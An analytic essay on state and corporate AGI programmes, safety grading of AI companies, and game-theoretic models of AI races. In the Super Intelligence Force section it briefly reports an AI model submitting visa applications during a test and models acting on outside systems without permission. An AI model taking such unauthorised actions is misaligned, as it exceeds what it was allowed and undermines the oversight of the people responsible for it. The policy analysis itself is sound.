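Congress hasn't created the commission's programme. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had "Winning the Race" in its title, was about American leadership in AI generally and didn't make AGI a national goal. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the plan as a call to remove regulations that hold American AI back. The plan also promoted data centres, electricity supply and exports. Its safety measures included research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and tests of the most advanced models for national security risks.

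The plan may still bring AGI closer, because lighter rules and more electricity help every AI developer, including the companies that openly seek AGI. The largest of them probably gain the most because they need the most power.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project returned in November 2025, this time for a programme to use AI in scientific research. In the executive order launching the Genesis Mission, Trump compared the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the wartime project. *Trump orders 'Genesis Mission' for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the government would work with technology companies and universities to turn its data into discoveries. The order directed the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories, to build a shared platform for training scientific models and running AI agents that test hypotheses.

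The Trump administration has announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, with commitments from more than 15 federal agencies (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The Department of Energy (2026) announced that partners had promised at least $800 million more. In July 2026 the department also selected the first research teams to develop AI tools that speed up work on energy, basic science and national security (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026).

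There are 278 of these projects, and the largest is about nuclear power. Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) describes an award of $60 million over three years to a project led by Idaho National Laboratory, which hopes to halve both the time it takes to develop a reactor and the cost of running one. By Bengio and colleagues' estimate, that award wouldn't pay for developing a leading general-purpose model. The full $5 billion would if one laboratory received all of it, but the government is dividing it among many agencies. Stargate, the private data-centre project, has a planned budget 100 times that $5 billion.

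Genesis therefore doesn't look like an AGI programme under another name, but it does involve general-purpose AI. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy signed agreements with 24 organisations interested in taking part. These include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which make the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models. The agreements don't show which model each project uses. The department also wants to release models with open weights, which anyone can download and adapt.

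A state can thus sponsor very general systems while aiming only at better reactors and materials. An agent that plans experiments and writes code for fusion researchers could probably do similar work for AI researchers. The executive order's safeguards for the shared platform mainly concern classified information, suppliers and cybersecurity. They would help against theft and some kinds of misuse, but less against an agent that uses authorised access to pursue the wrong goal.

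### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Official American interest in AGI itself is clearest at the Pentagon. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), introduced in July 2025, would have required the defence secretary to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". That December, Congress ordered a similar body in the annual defence act but called it the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". The compromise version of the act still required the committee to consider the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

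Congress gave the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee the job of preparing for AGI, but no mandate to build it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, describe the committee as the place where senior Pentagon officials will make policy on evaluating and governing such systems and reducing their risks. The committee must also study what adversaries are doing, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. It must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

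In this case, naming AGI brought an official duty to consider its risks, which the commission's proposal to build AGI lacked. This modestly supports the idea that an explicit aim can increase attention to safety, although the committee aims only to study AGI. The committee's work could also lead to a race, because its members would be well placed to ask for an American programme if they concluded that an adversary was close to AGI.

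Most of the Pentagon's current AI policy is about using systems that companies already make. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) notes that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. The directive, signed in June, promotes wider adoption of AI in national security and calls for systems that people can steer and control. This aim is narrower than building AGI, but it isn't necessarily less dangerous. An error that would only be annoying in an office could contribute to deaths if a general-purpose model made it during a military operation.

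### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force. Its stated task is to coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) explains that Trump has been trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence". The force's name therefore refers to AI in general and does not indicate that it is the AGI project the commission wanted.

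Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The task force had conflicting goals from the start. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that it had 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and was also supposed to stop the government from regulating too much.

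Its work since then has been mostly about safety. The force adopted its charter on 15 October, so the 120 days end in mid-February 2027. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: attacks on computer systems and vital infrastructure, biological threats and other dangers from technology with peaceful uses, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The third is close to what alignment researchers call loss of control.

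Michael is also building a system through which AI companies can warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's first case involved an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. The force's leaders told companies they wouldn't tolerate late reporting or inadequate fixes. But they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, so it's unclear what would happen to a company that ignored this warning.

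The task force also oversees the Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI company leaders signed in September 2026. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", while a news report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls it "nonbinding". Both descriptions can be true, since a company could break a moral promise without breaking the law.

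The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to agree on the first deadlines. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By then the companies must also announce how they will introduce internal controls to monitor alignment and stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by the end of January 2027, when the companies also "aim" to have independent committees of their boards review compliance.

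These measures address loss of control more directly than anything in the commission's proposal or the Genesis order. They came from a government that was supervising private AI developers. Several of those developers had recently disclosed that their models had acted on outside systems without permission. A government can therefore take an interest in alignment without building AGI itself. It may even supervise more strictly if it has no project of its own to protect, although the American government also wants these companies to stay ahead of China.

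The name could still cause trouble abroad. Chinese officials might read that the head of US intelligence leads a force meant to keep America ahead in superintelligence, and find this as hard to interpret as Americans find 通用人工智能 in a Chinese plan. If they took the name literally, the task force could provoke some of the same reaction as a real AGI programme without doing any AGI research.

### Other governments

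Russia was early to name something like AGI in its national AI strategy, which Vladimir Putin approved in October 2019. The strategy discusses "strong" AI that could think and solve varied problems as people do, and calls creating it a complex scientific and technical problem. Like the line on AGI theory in China's 2017 plan, this treats AGI as a research topic and doesn't commit the state to building it by any date.

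The European Commission was more concrete about computing power. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, it expected the next generation of models to move towards AGI that matches human abilities, and it proposed "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. The European Union hopes to raise €20 billion for up to five of them. The EU would help pay for the equipment, and companies and researchers would decide what to train. They would be subject to the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

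The Department of Energy announced a $1 billion partnership that makes Japan the first foreign partner in Genesis, the American science programme. Because the programme's declared aim is scientific research, other countries can join without endorsing a race to AGI. That would be harder with a programme like the one the commission proposed.

The table compares the main American and European measures with China's current plan.

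| Programme | Declared aim | Money | Safety provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commission's proposal, 2024 (not adopted) | Reach AGI first | Multiyear funding, with no amount given | None in the recommendation |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Lead in AI generally | No single budget | Research on controlling AI, and tests for national security risks |
| Genesis Mission, from 2025 | Apply AI to science | Over $5 billion from federal agencies, over $800 million from partners, and a $1 billion partnership with Japan | Security requirements for the shared platform |
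| Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, from 2026 | Study AGI and other advanced AI | Not stated | Policy on evaluation, governance and risk |
| Super Intelligence Force, from 2026 | Lead in AI and oversee its developers | Not stated | Incident reporting, and voluntary audits and controls |
| EU gigafactories, proposed in 2025 | Provide computing power for advanced models | €20 billion sought | Risk duties for developers under the AI Act |
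| China's Five-Year Plan, 2026 to 2030 | Spread AI through the economy and "explore" paths to AGI | None attached to the AGI goal | Risk monitoring and emergency response for AI in general |

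## Counts of AGI projects and their attention to safety

Many companies and university groups already aim at AGI, so their record offers some evidence on whether that aim makes developers more careful. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute surveyed AGI projects in 2017 and 2020. More recently, the Future of Life Institute has had outside experts grade the leading AI companies on safety twice a year. Both found that a few developers do much more on safety than the rest, but neither compared developers who aim at AGI with similar developers who don't.

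### How the surveyors found and graded projects

In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) compiled the first list of AGI projects and counted 45. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the search covered 11 technical surveys, several years of the field's journal and conference papers, two online lists and the web.

For the *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) also searched Crunchbase, a company database, and GitHub, a code-sharing site. They counted 72 active projects in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from better searching, since they also found 70 projects that had been active in 2017.

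The surveyors recorded seven attributes of each project: its type of institution, whether its code was public, its military connections, its country, its stated goals, its engagement with AGI safety, and its size. They rated engagement with safety as "active" if the project had dedicated safety efforts, "moderate" if it only acknowledged the issue, "dismissive" if its leaders argued that the concerns were misguided, and "unspecified" if the surveyors found too little information to tell.

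These grades show whether a project engaged with safety in public, but not how well. DeepMind and OpenAI were graded "active" because they researched long-term safety together. Cyc, a project in Texas to give computers common sense, got the same grade because a partner company advertised that its software could justify its conclusions. Monad, a small American company, was graded "moderate" even though its founder thought safety needed no attention if developers built AGI properly.

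### The 2020 results

Of the 72 projects, 18 were active on safety, 12 were moderate, 4 were dismissive and 38 were unspecified. The unspecified projects, just over half of the total, apparently didn't consider safety worth publicising, though this doesn't prove that they neglected it.

Only three projects were based wholly or partly in government. Two belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and both were classed as unspecified on safety. The third was FLOWERS, a French robotics project shared between a state research institute and a public college. It was classed as active on safety because its researchers had studied safety in interactions between robots and people, which is a very different problem from preventing a superhuman machine from escaping control.

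Nine projects had military connections, mostly through grants for basic research. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government project and inferred that no government was aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage.

The table shows how many projects of each type were active or moderate on safety.

| Where the project was based | Projects | Active or moderate on safety |
|---|---|---|
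| Companies only | 42 | 19 (45%) |
| Universities only | 13 | 5 (38%) |
| Nonprofits only | 4 | 3 (75%) |
| Government only | 2 | 0 |
| University plus government or a company | 2 | 1 |
| No institution, or a nonprofit plus a company | 9 | 2 |
| All | 72 | 30 (42%) |

The survey identified two main clusters of projects. The first was made up of companies that aimed to benefit humanity and were active on safety. The second was made up of academic projects that aimed to advance knowledge and weren't active on safety, and many of these had military research funding. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute also describes a third cluster, of small companies with various goals that weren't active on safety.

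The clusters make some sense, because a researcher who sees AGI as an intellectual challenge may treat building it as worthwhile in itself and give little thought to the consequences. But the difference between universities and companies is small. If one more university project had acknowledged the safety issue, universities would have been slightly ahead, at 46% to 45%. Projects differed more by stated goal than by type of institution. Of the 20 projects with purely humanitarian goals, 11 were active or moderate on safety, compared with 4 of the 11 with purely intellectual goals.

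Military-funded projects don't seem to be less attentive to safety either. Three of the nine projects with military connections (Cyc and two university projects that model the human mind, Leabra and LIDA) were active on safety, compared with a quarter of all projects. Nine projects are too few for this difference to mean much.

The four largest projects differ more clearly. DeepMind and OpenAI, which said they were building AGI, were both active on safety. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, which were publicly funded attempts to simulate brains, both had unspecified attention to safety. The organisers of the Human Brain Project did think about ethics. The European Commission, which committed $1 billion to it over ten years, restricted it to civilian purposes, and a project report discussed military misuse of its published science. The organisers may have given less thought to AGI safety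 because they saw themselves as doing neuroscience and medicine. This would support the idea that naming AGI as the goal encourages safety work, though the comparison covers only four projects.

### What the surveys cannot show

Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, unless they explicitly aimed at AGI. There were too many deep-learning projects to examine individually. Leaving them out removed the most useful comparison group, people building similar systems without the declared aim. Projects using other techniques could be included without calling themselves AGI projects, but the surveyors didn't report separate safety grades for projects included this way.

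The surveyors also left out 39 projects that claimed to work on AGI but showed little sign of doing so. They suspected that some used the term to attract attention, much as Inner Mongolia's officials later used it for a business competition. A project that declares AGI as its aim may therefore be doing no research on AGI or its safety.

Because the surveyors relied on public statements, a project could look safer by publishing more. They also searched only in English, and their list doesn't include the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020. Six of the projects they found had been active in 2017 but weren't publicly visible then. Those were small companies that later put up websites, whereas a secret military programme might never do so. The survey is therefore good evidence that no government was openly running a large AGI project in 2020, but weak evidence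 against secret ones.

The number of projects is also not a good measure of danger. In some models of AGI races, more teams mean more risk, but 53 of the 72 projects were small or fairly small, and some were one person's hobby.

### Grades for the leading companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses safety work at nine companies in more detail. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous abilities, protection for whistleblowers, and research on controlling AI. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas against absolute standards, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most, and the institute averaged their grades.

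The "existential safety" area covers how well a company is preparing for systems that match or exceed human abilities, including its strategy, its monitoring of models used internally, and its support for safety research.

| Company | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Overall grade | Previous grade, December 2025 | Existential safety | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
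| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | D- | D | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | No |

Declaring an AGI aim isn't enough to make a company careful. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all pursue AGI, according to their leaders, but their scores range from 2.28 down to 0.47. Fitzgerald and colleagues looked for an AGI project at Alibaba in 2020 and found none. The company has since adopted the aim but still hasn't published a safety framework.

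Country doesn't explain the scores either. The three companies that failed are American, Chinese and European. The Chinese companies may look worse than they are, because they must follow binding regulations and so have less reason to make voluntary promises. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to allow for this. Even so, the reviewers credited Zhipu's grade largely to regulation rather than the company's own efforts, and one called leaving the problem to government "complete passivity".

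Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, and they took the bottom four places. Perhaps careless companies are less willing to answer questions, or reviewers gave low grades where they had little evidence. The institute admits that it can't easily tell poor safety practice from poor disclosure. It also counts answering the survey as one of its 37 indicators, so not answering directly lowers a company's grade.

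The institute is a campaign group, so it isn't neutral. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it's safe and controllable. A company racing to build superintelligence is unlikely to endorse that, so the index partly measures agreement with the institute's politics. But one indicator out of 37 can't account for the gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

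Even the best companies did badly on existential safety. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but scored them above the rest for their research and their support for outside researchers. The finding that there was no strategy is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's long paper on AGI safety, unless the reviewers wanted a strategy that commits the company to act. Aiming at AGI may well lead a company to write about the danger, but these reviewers didn't think what the companies wrote was a credible plan. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the previous December, had reached much the same view of the strongest companies.

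The index has the same gap as the older surveys, since all nine companies develop advanced general-purpose AI. A fair test would compare companies that have similar models but different aims, or follow one company before and after it began aiming at AGI. Without such a test, nobody can say how much of Anthropic's or OpenAI's safety work is due to aiming at AGI and how much to having powerful models, which give any developer more to worry about.

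### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues were fairly hopeful that developers could avoid a dangerous race. Most of the larger projects were in the United States or allied countries, many had similar humanitarian goals, and DeepMind and OpenAI were working together on safety.

By 2026 competition was weakening the companies' promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all loosened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, according to the Future of Life Institute. The four included the companies that had written the most detailed safety frameworks. Some now made their caution depend on what competitors did. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board".

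Anthropic has the highest grade but has attracted the strongest criticism. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, the journalist Nolan (2026) describes it as a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity, and reports that it is losing allies who helped make it. On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control "yet races to build it first", and conclude that the company is "not a safe AI company".

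Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the organisers accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, of dropping its unilateral pause commitments in February, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories include AI safety researchers, but also accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Accelerationists presumably aren't objecting that Anthropic moves too quickly, so the length and variety of the list of signatories aren't good evidence that Anthropic is dangerous.

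Max Tegmark also signed the statement, four months after the institute he chairs ranked Anthropic first. These positions are compatible because a C+ is a poor grade even if every other company did worse, and because the index mostly grades a company's precautions, while the statement is mainly about its speed and power.

Anthropic says it supports the option to slow or pause frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on verifiable terms. OpenAI has said much the same. The usual argument for such conditions is that a company that stopped alone would fall behind while doing little to reduce the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes the result as a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them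 further.

The disagreement is largely about whether a careful company near the front makes the race safer, by developing safety methods that others copy, or faster, by pushing its rivals to hurry. The index can't settle this because it doesn't measure how much a company speeds up its rivals, so a developer could earn a better grade and still increase the total risk.

### Whether this applies to governments

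There is some reason to expect a government that aims at AGI to do more safety work than one that funds brain research or factory robots. But the companies that do the most safety work may have been worried about AGI before they decided to build it, as Anthropic was. In that case, their worry led them both to pursue AGI and to work on safety. A government that pursued AGI because it feared China, as the US-China commission wanted Congress to do, wouldn't necessarily share that worry.

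Companies also have reasons to be seen as safe that a government laboratory would lack. A reputation for safety helps them attract investors, staff and customers, and the signatories accuse Anthropic of using its reputation that way. A state programme gets its money from a legislature and can keep its methods secret. It might still take safety seriously, but outsiders would have little information on which to grade it.

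A private company can refuse a government's demands, though it may lose business by doing so. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The company has still done some military work, and the index's reviewers criticised part of it. Managers of a state laboratory would probably find it harder to refuse such demands, which matters for the risk of misuse by the state itself.

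The weakening of pause pledges probably applies most directly to governments. If companies won't stop unless their rivals do, governments that fear military defeat have at least as much reason to set the same condition. Governments can also impose a common rule on companies. The EU already places safety duties on developers of general-purpose models, and Illinois has passed a requirement for independent audits. Nobody has that authority over the United States and China. However, a state project without domestic rivals or shareholders could wait if its leaders believed it was well ahead.

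The index's criticisms of the companies also suggest checking whether anyone independent of a state programme's leaders can halt a model's release. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisers, and reviewers couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Before the work began, a government could give an independent official the power to do so. The US-China commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project didn't give anyone that power.

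## Models of how much safety rivals give up in a race

Developers that refuse to pause unless their rivals do may still fear a disaster as much as anyone. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can show how such developers end up taking risks that none of them wants. Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The model includes competing teams but no governments, though a state could be one of the teams or change how the others behave.

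### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI before precautions slow it down. Capability is random, with every value from 0 to µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds AI first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 leaves a 30% risk of disaster.

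The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If µ is 10, the teams' skill levels usually differ by several points, so the extra 1 rarely changes who wins. If µ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any team with complete precautions, no matter how skilled the more careful team is.

Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival succeeding. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

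Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. How much safety the teams give up in that equilibrium depends on what they know.

### What the teams know about each other

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams face the same problem and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the better odds raise its expected payoff by esε/µ. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. In equilibrium these two effects are equal, which gives s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en)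 when µ is less than en, and 0 otherwise.

Armstrong and colleagues defend the assumption that a team doesn't know its own capability by arguing that AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which route led there. That was a fair description in 2013, but it fits less well now that companies can measure how much each new model improves.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. A weak team has little to lose by taking risks because it will probably lose the race anyway, while a strong team will probably win and so has more reason to make sure that its AI works. In equilibrium, a team's safety level is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, this is x/(1 + e). The most capable team still wins, so the danger comes from races in which even that team is weak. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI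 Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tests with human players, where those who fell behind chose unsafe development more often.

If all capabilities are public, only the gap between the best two teams, ∆ (delta), matters. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can match its score by choosing s − ∆. Winning that way would be worth s − ∆ to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = ∆/e, so the leader can choose a safety level of ∆/e, again up to 1, before the second team is better off overtaking it. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes 30% of full precautions and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

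The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 44% | 40% |

Information raises the danger in this model because teams can see when taking risks would help them win. A team that knows nothing about where it stands already has an even chance of beating a single rival, so it has a lot to lose by cutting safety. When teams know more, either weak teams or closely matched ones take more risks, depending on what they know.

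The order of the last two columns flips because enmity affects them differently. With two teams and public information, the leader's safety level is ∆/e, so halving enmity doubles it, up to the maximum. The share of races in which the leader takes complete precautions rises from 11% to 44%. With private information the safety level is x/(1 + e), and halving enmity raises it by only a third. Friendlier teams spend more of their capability on safety, which leaves their scores closer together. A team can then overtake more potential rivals by cutting safety slightly, and this temptation undoes part of the benefit of lower enmity.

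Friendly rivals should not always share what they know. If µ is 2 instead of 1.5 and enmity is still 0.5, the risk is 19% with private information and 23% with public. Private information is dangerous only when every team is weak, and as µ grows this becomes rare faster than a close race between the top two teams, which is when public information is dangerous. The advice therefore depends on µ, which nobody has measured for AI.

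### Luck, and rivals who can respond

The highest score always wins in this model, so a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption for two states developing a dangerous military technology. The state with the higher score is only more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on a parameter called decisiveness. When decisiveness is zero, chance alone decides the winner. As it grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

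More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting corners on safety does more to improve a state's chance of winning. Public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the main simulation, which sets enmity at 0.9, this happens above a decisiveness of about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 multiplies a state's odds of winning by roughly 1.8. Below that level, two states that know they are close both become much more careful, because a small sacrifice of safety no longer decides the race.

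Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a field's development and to rise as the goal gets closer. In 2023 they warned that hype about language models might make states take needless risks, partly because experts thought human-level AI was still decades away. That forecast is now outdated. If OpenAI's president is even roughly right that AGI has arrived, the race is in its late phase, when knowing that a rival is close does the most harm.

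Their best historical example is the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's boast in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States didn't give up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Rivals might respond similarly to a government that announces an AGI programme without showing what it can do. The example doesn't test the model, though, because the two countries were competing largely over the number of missiles, and the model is about how safely states develop a new technology.

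In all these models, teams choose their safety level once. Real developers can watch each other for years and change course, which can reverse the conclusion about secrecy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Both firms may advance only as fast as safety research if each expects the other to respond to cheating by racing.

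That threat works only if cheating is visible. If a firm's newest models stay hidden until release, the firm can build up a lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. When the hazard is low, mutual restraint fails however short the delay in responding is. At intermediate levels of hazard, restraint survives only if the delay is short. When the hazard is high enough, restraint can survive any delay, although a race is also a possible equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that maximise profits, but they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

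The two conclusions about information are compatible. Knowing a rival's capability is dangerous if states can only respond by speeding up, but useful if it helps them enforce an agreement not to race. Keeping a state AGI project secret might therefore make a race less dangerous if it was going to happen anyway, but it might also undermine an agreement that would have prevented one.

### What a state's aim would change

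A state that starts its own AGI project adds a team. In the table, going from two teams to three raises the risk in every case except the one with no information and low enmity. A state that merges existing teams has the opposite effect, and a single remaining team would have no reason to cut safety because it would have no rivals. In practice, the merger would have to include foreign teams to leave only one.

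Adding teams can lower the risk. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, a larger field makes it less likely that the best team is a weak one. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. The benefit is small, and the race was already fairly safe with two teams.

Enmity could matter more than the number of teams. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that it combines how hostile the rivals are with how much power the winner gains. A programme that declares it aims to reach AGI first could increase both, by making the competition openly national and by suggesting that the winner will dominate. Suppose the US government merges two American teams that are competing with one Chinese team. If enmity also rises from 0.5 to 1, the risk goes up from 44% to 50% with private information, and from 40% to 52% with public information.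 This calculation is crude because the model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, although two companies in San Francisco presumably fear each other less than either fears a foreign army.

A state has less influence over the returns to risk-taking, which depend mostly on the technology. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which skipping precautions gains little. A government funder could do this whether or not it was aiming at AGI. The funder could also help the leading team pull further ahead, which makes a race safer in the public-information case of their model. The effect of a wider lead depends, however, on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding when to use a technology they haven't yet made safe, and finds that a moderately hostile state holds back unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues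 report from related work that a wider gap increases risk when enmity is high.

Another assumption, that only the winner can cause a disaster, probably makes the original model too optimistic. A company in third place can also lose control of a powerful AI system. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, both sides take fewer precautions because each gets less of the benefit of its own care, as with any shared good. They also find that a normally careful democracy cuts safety when it faces a less careful autocracy.

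### Who enters, and why

The models so far fix the number of teams and require every team to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets two countries also choose a moratorium. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Naudé and Dimitri, who use an all-pay contest to argue that taxes and public procurement could make an AGI race less dangerous. In such a contest, teams choose how much to spend, if anything, and losers don't get their money back.

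Two teams compete for a prize worth 1. A team that spends x units, at a cost of k each, wins with probability ax/(b + x + y), where y is its rival's spending, a is the best chance that the team's technology allows, and b reflects how hard the research is. Each team wants the highest chance of winning it can get without spending more than it expects to win. It therefore keeps spending until the total, x + y, reaches a/k − b, where it breaks even. The team with the higher limit spends past the point at which its rival could break even, so the rival stays out.

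For example, let b be 2 and k be 0.1 for both teams, while a is 0.8 for the stronger team and 0.6 for the weaker. Their limits are 6 and 4. The stronger team spends 6 and has a 60% chance of building AGI, and the weaker team spends nothing. But if the stronger team wanted the largest profit instead of the best chance of winning, it would spend only 2 if it had no rival, which leaves room for the weaker team to spend too. In the new equilibrium, the stronger team spends 1.5 and the weaker spends 2.5, and the chance that either builds AGI falls to 45%.

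The teams' intentions therefore change both who competes and how likely AGI is. A state programme with orders to be first is like the team that wants to win, while an ordinary company is closer to the one that wants profit. By this logic, a state might drive companies out of the race and still make AGI more likely. A real government could go further than the model allows, because it doesn't have to break even.

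An intermediate prize, a reward for advanced AI that falls short of AGI, makes all teams willing to spend more. Naudé and Dimitri want governments to offer such prizes so that fewer teams can afford to compete, but the extra spending also makes AGI more likely. Companies already have a similar reward, since they can sell chatbots even if they never reach AGI. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out that a firm may still hold back when there is money to make, so that it can learn from the mistakes of rivals that experiment first.

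Under public procurement, the government would buy AGI. The government could write safety requirements into the contracts and make the firms cooperate, an arrangement close to nationalisation. Naudé and Dimitri would add a tax that rises with the danger of the system. In the example above, a 75% tax would make the stronger team drop out of the race.

These remedies depend heavily on factors outside the model. Teams in the model choose how much to spend but not how careful to be, so it can't show that procurement would make AGI safer. The tax requires officials to judge how dangerous an AGI is and to collect money from a company that may by then own the most powerful technology in the world. The prediction that only the strongest team enters holds only if every team wants the best chance of winning. Even then, teams with exactly equal limits can all enter. Many large companies now compete,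 so either they care about profit too or the model leaves out something important.

### A careful state competitor

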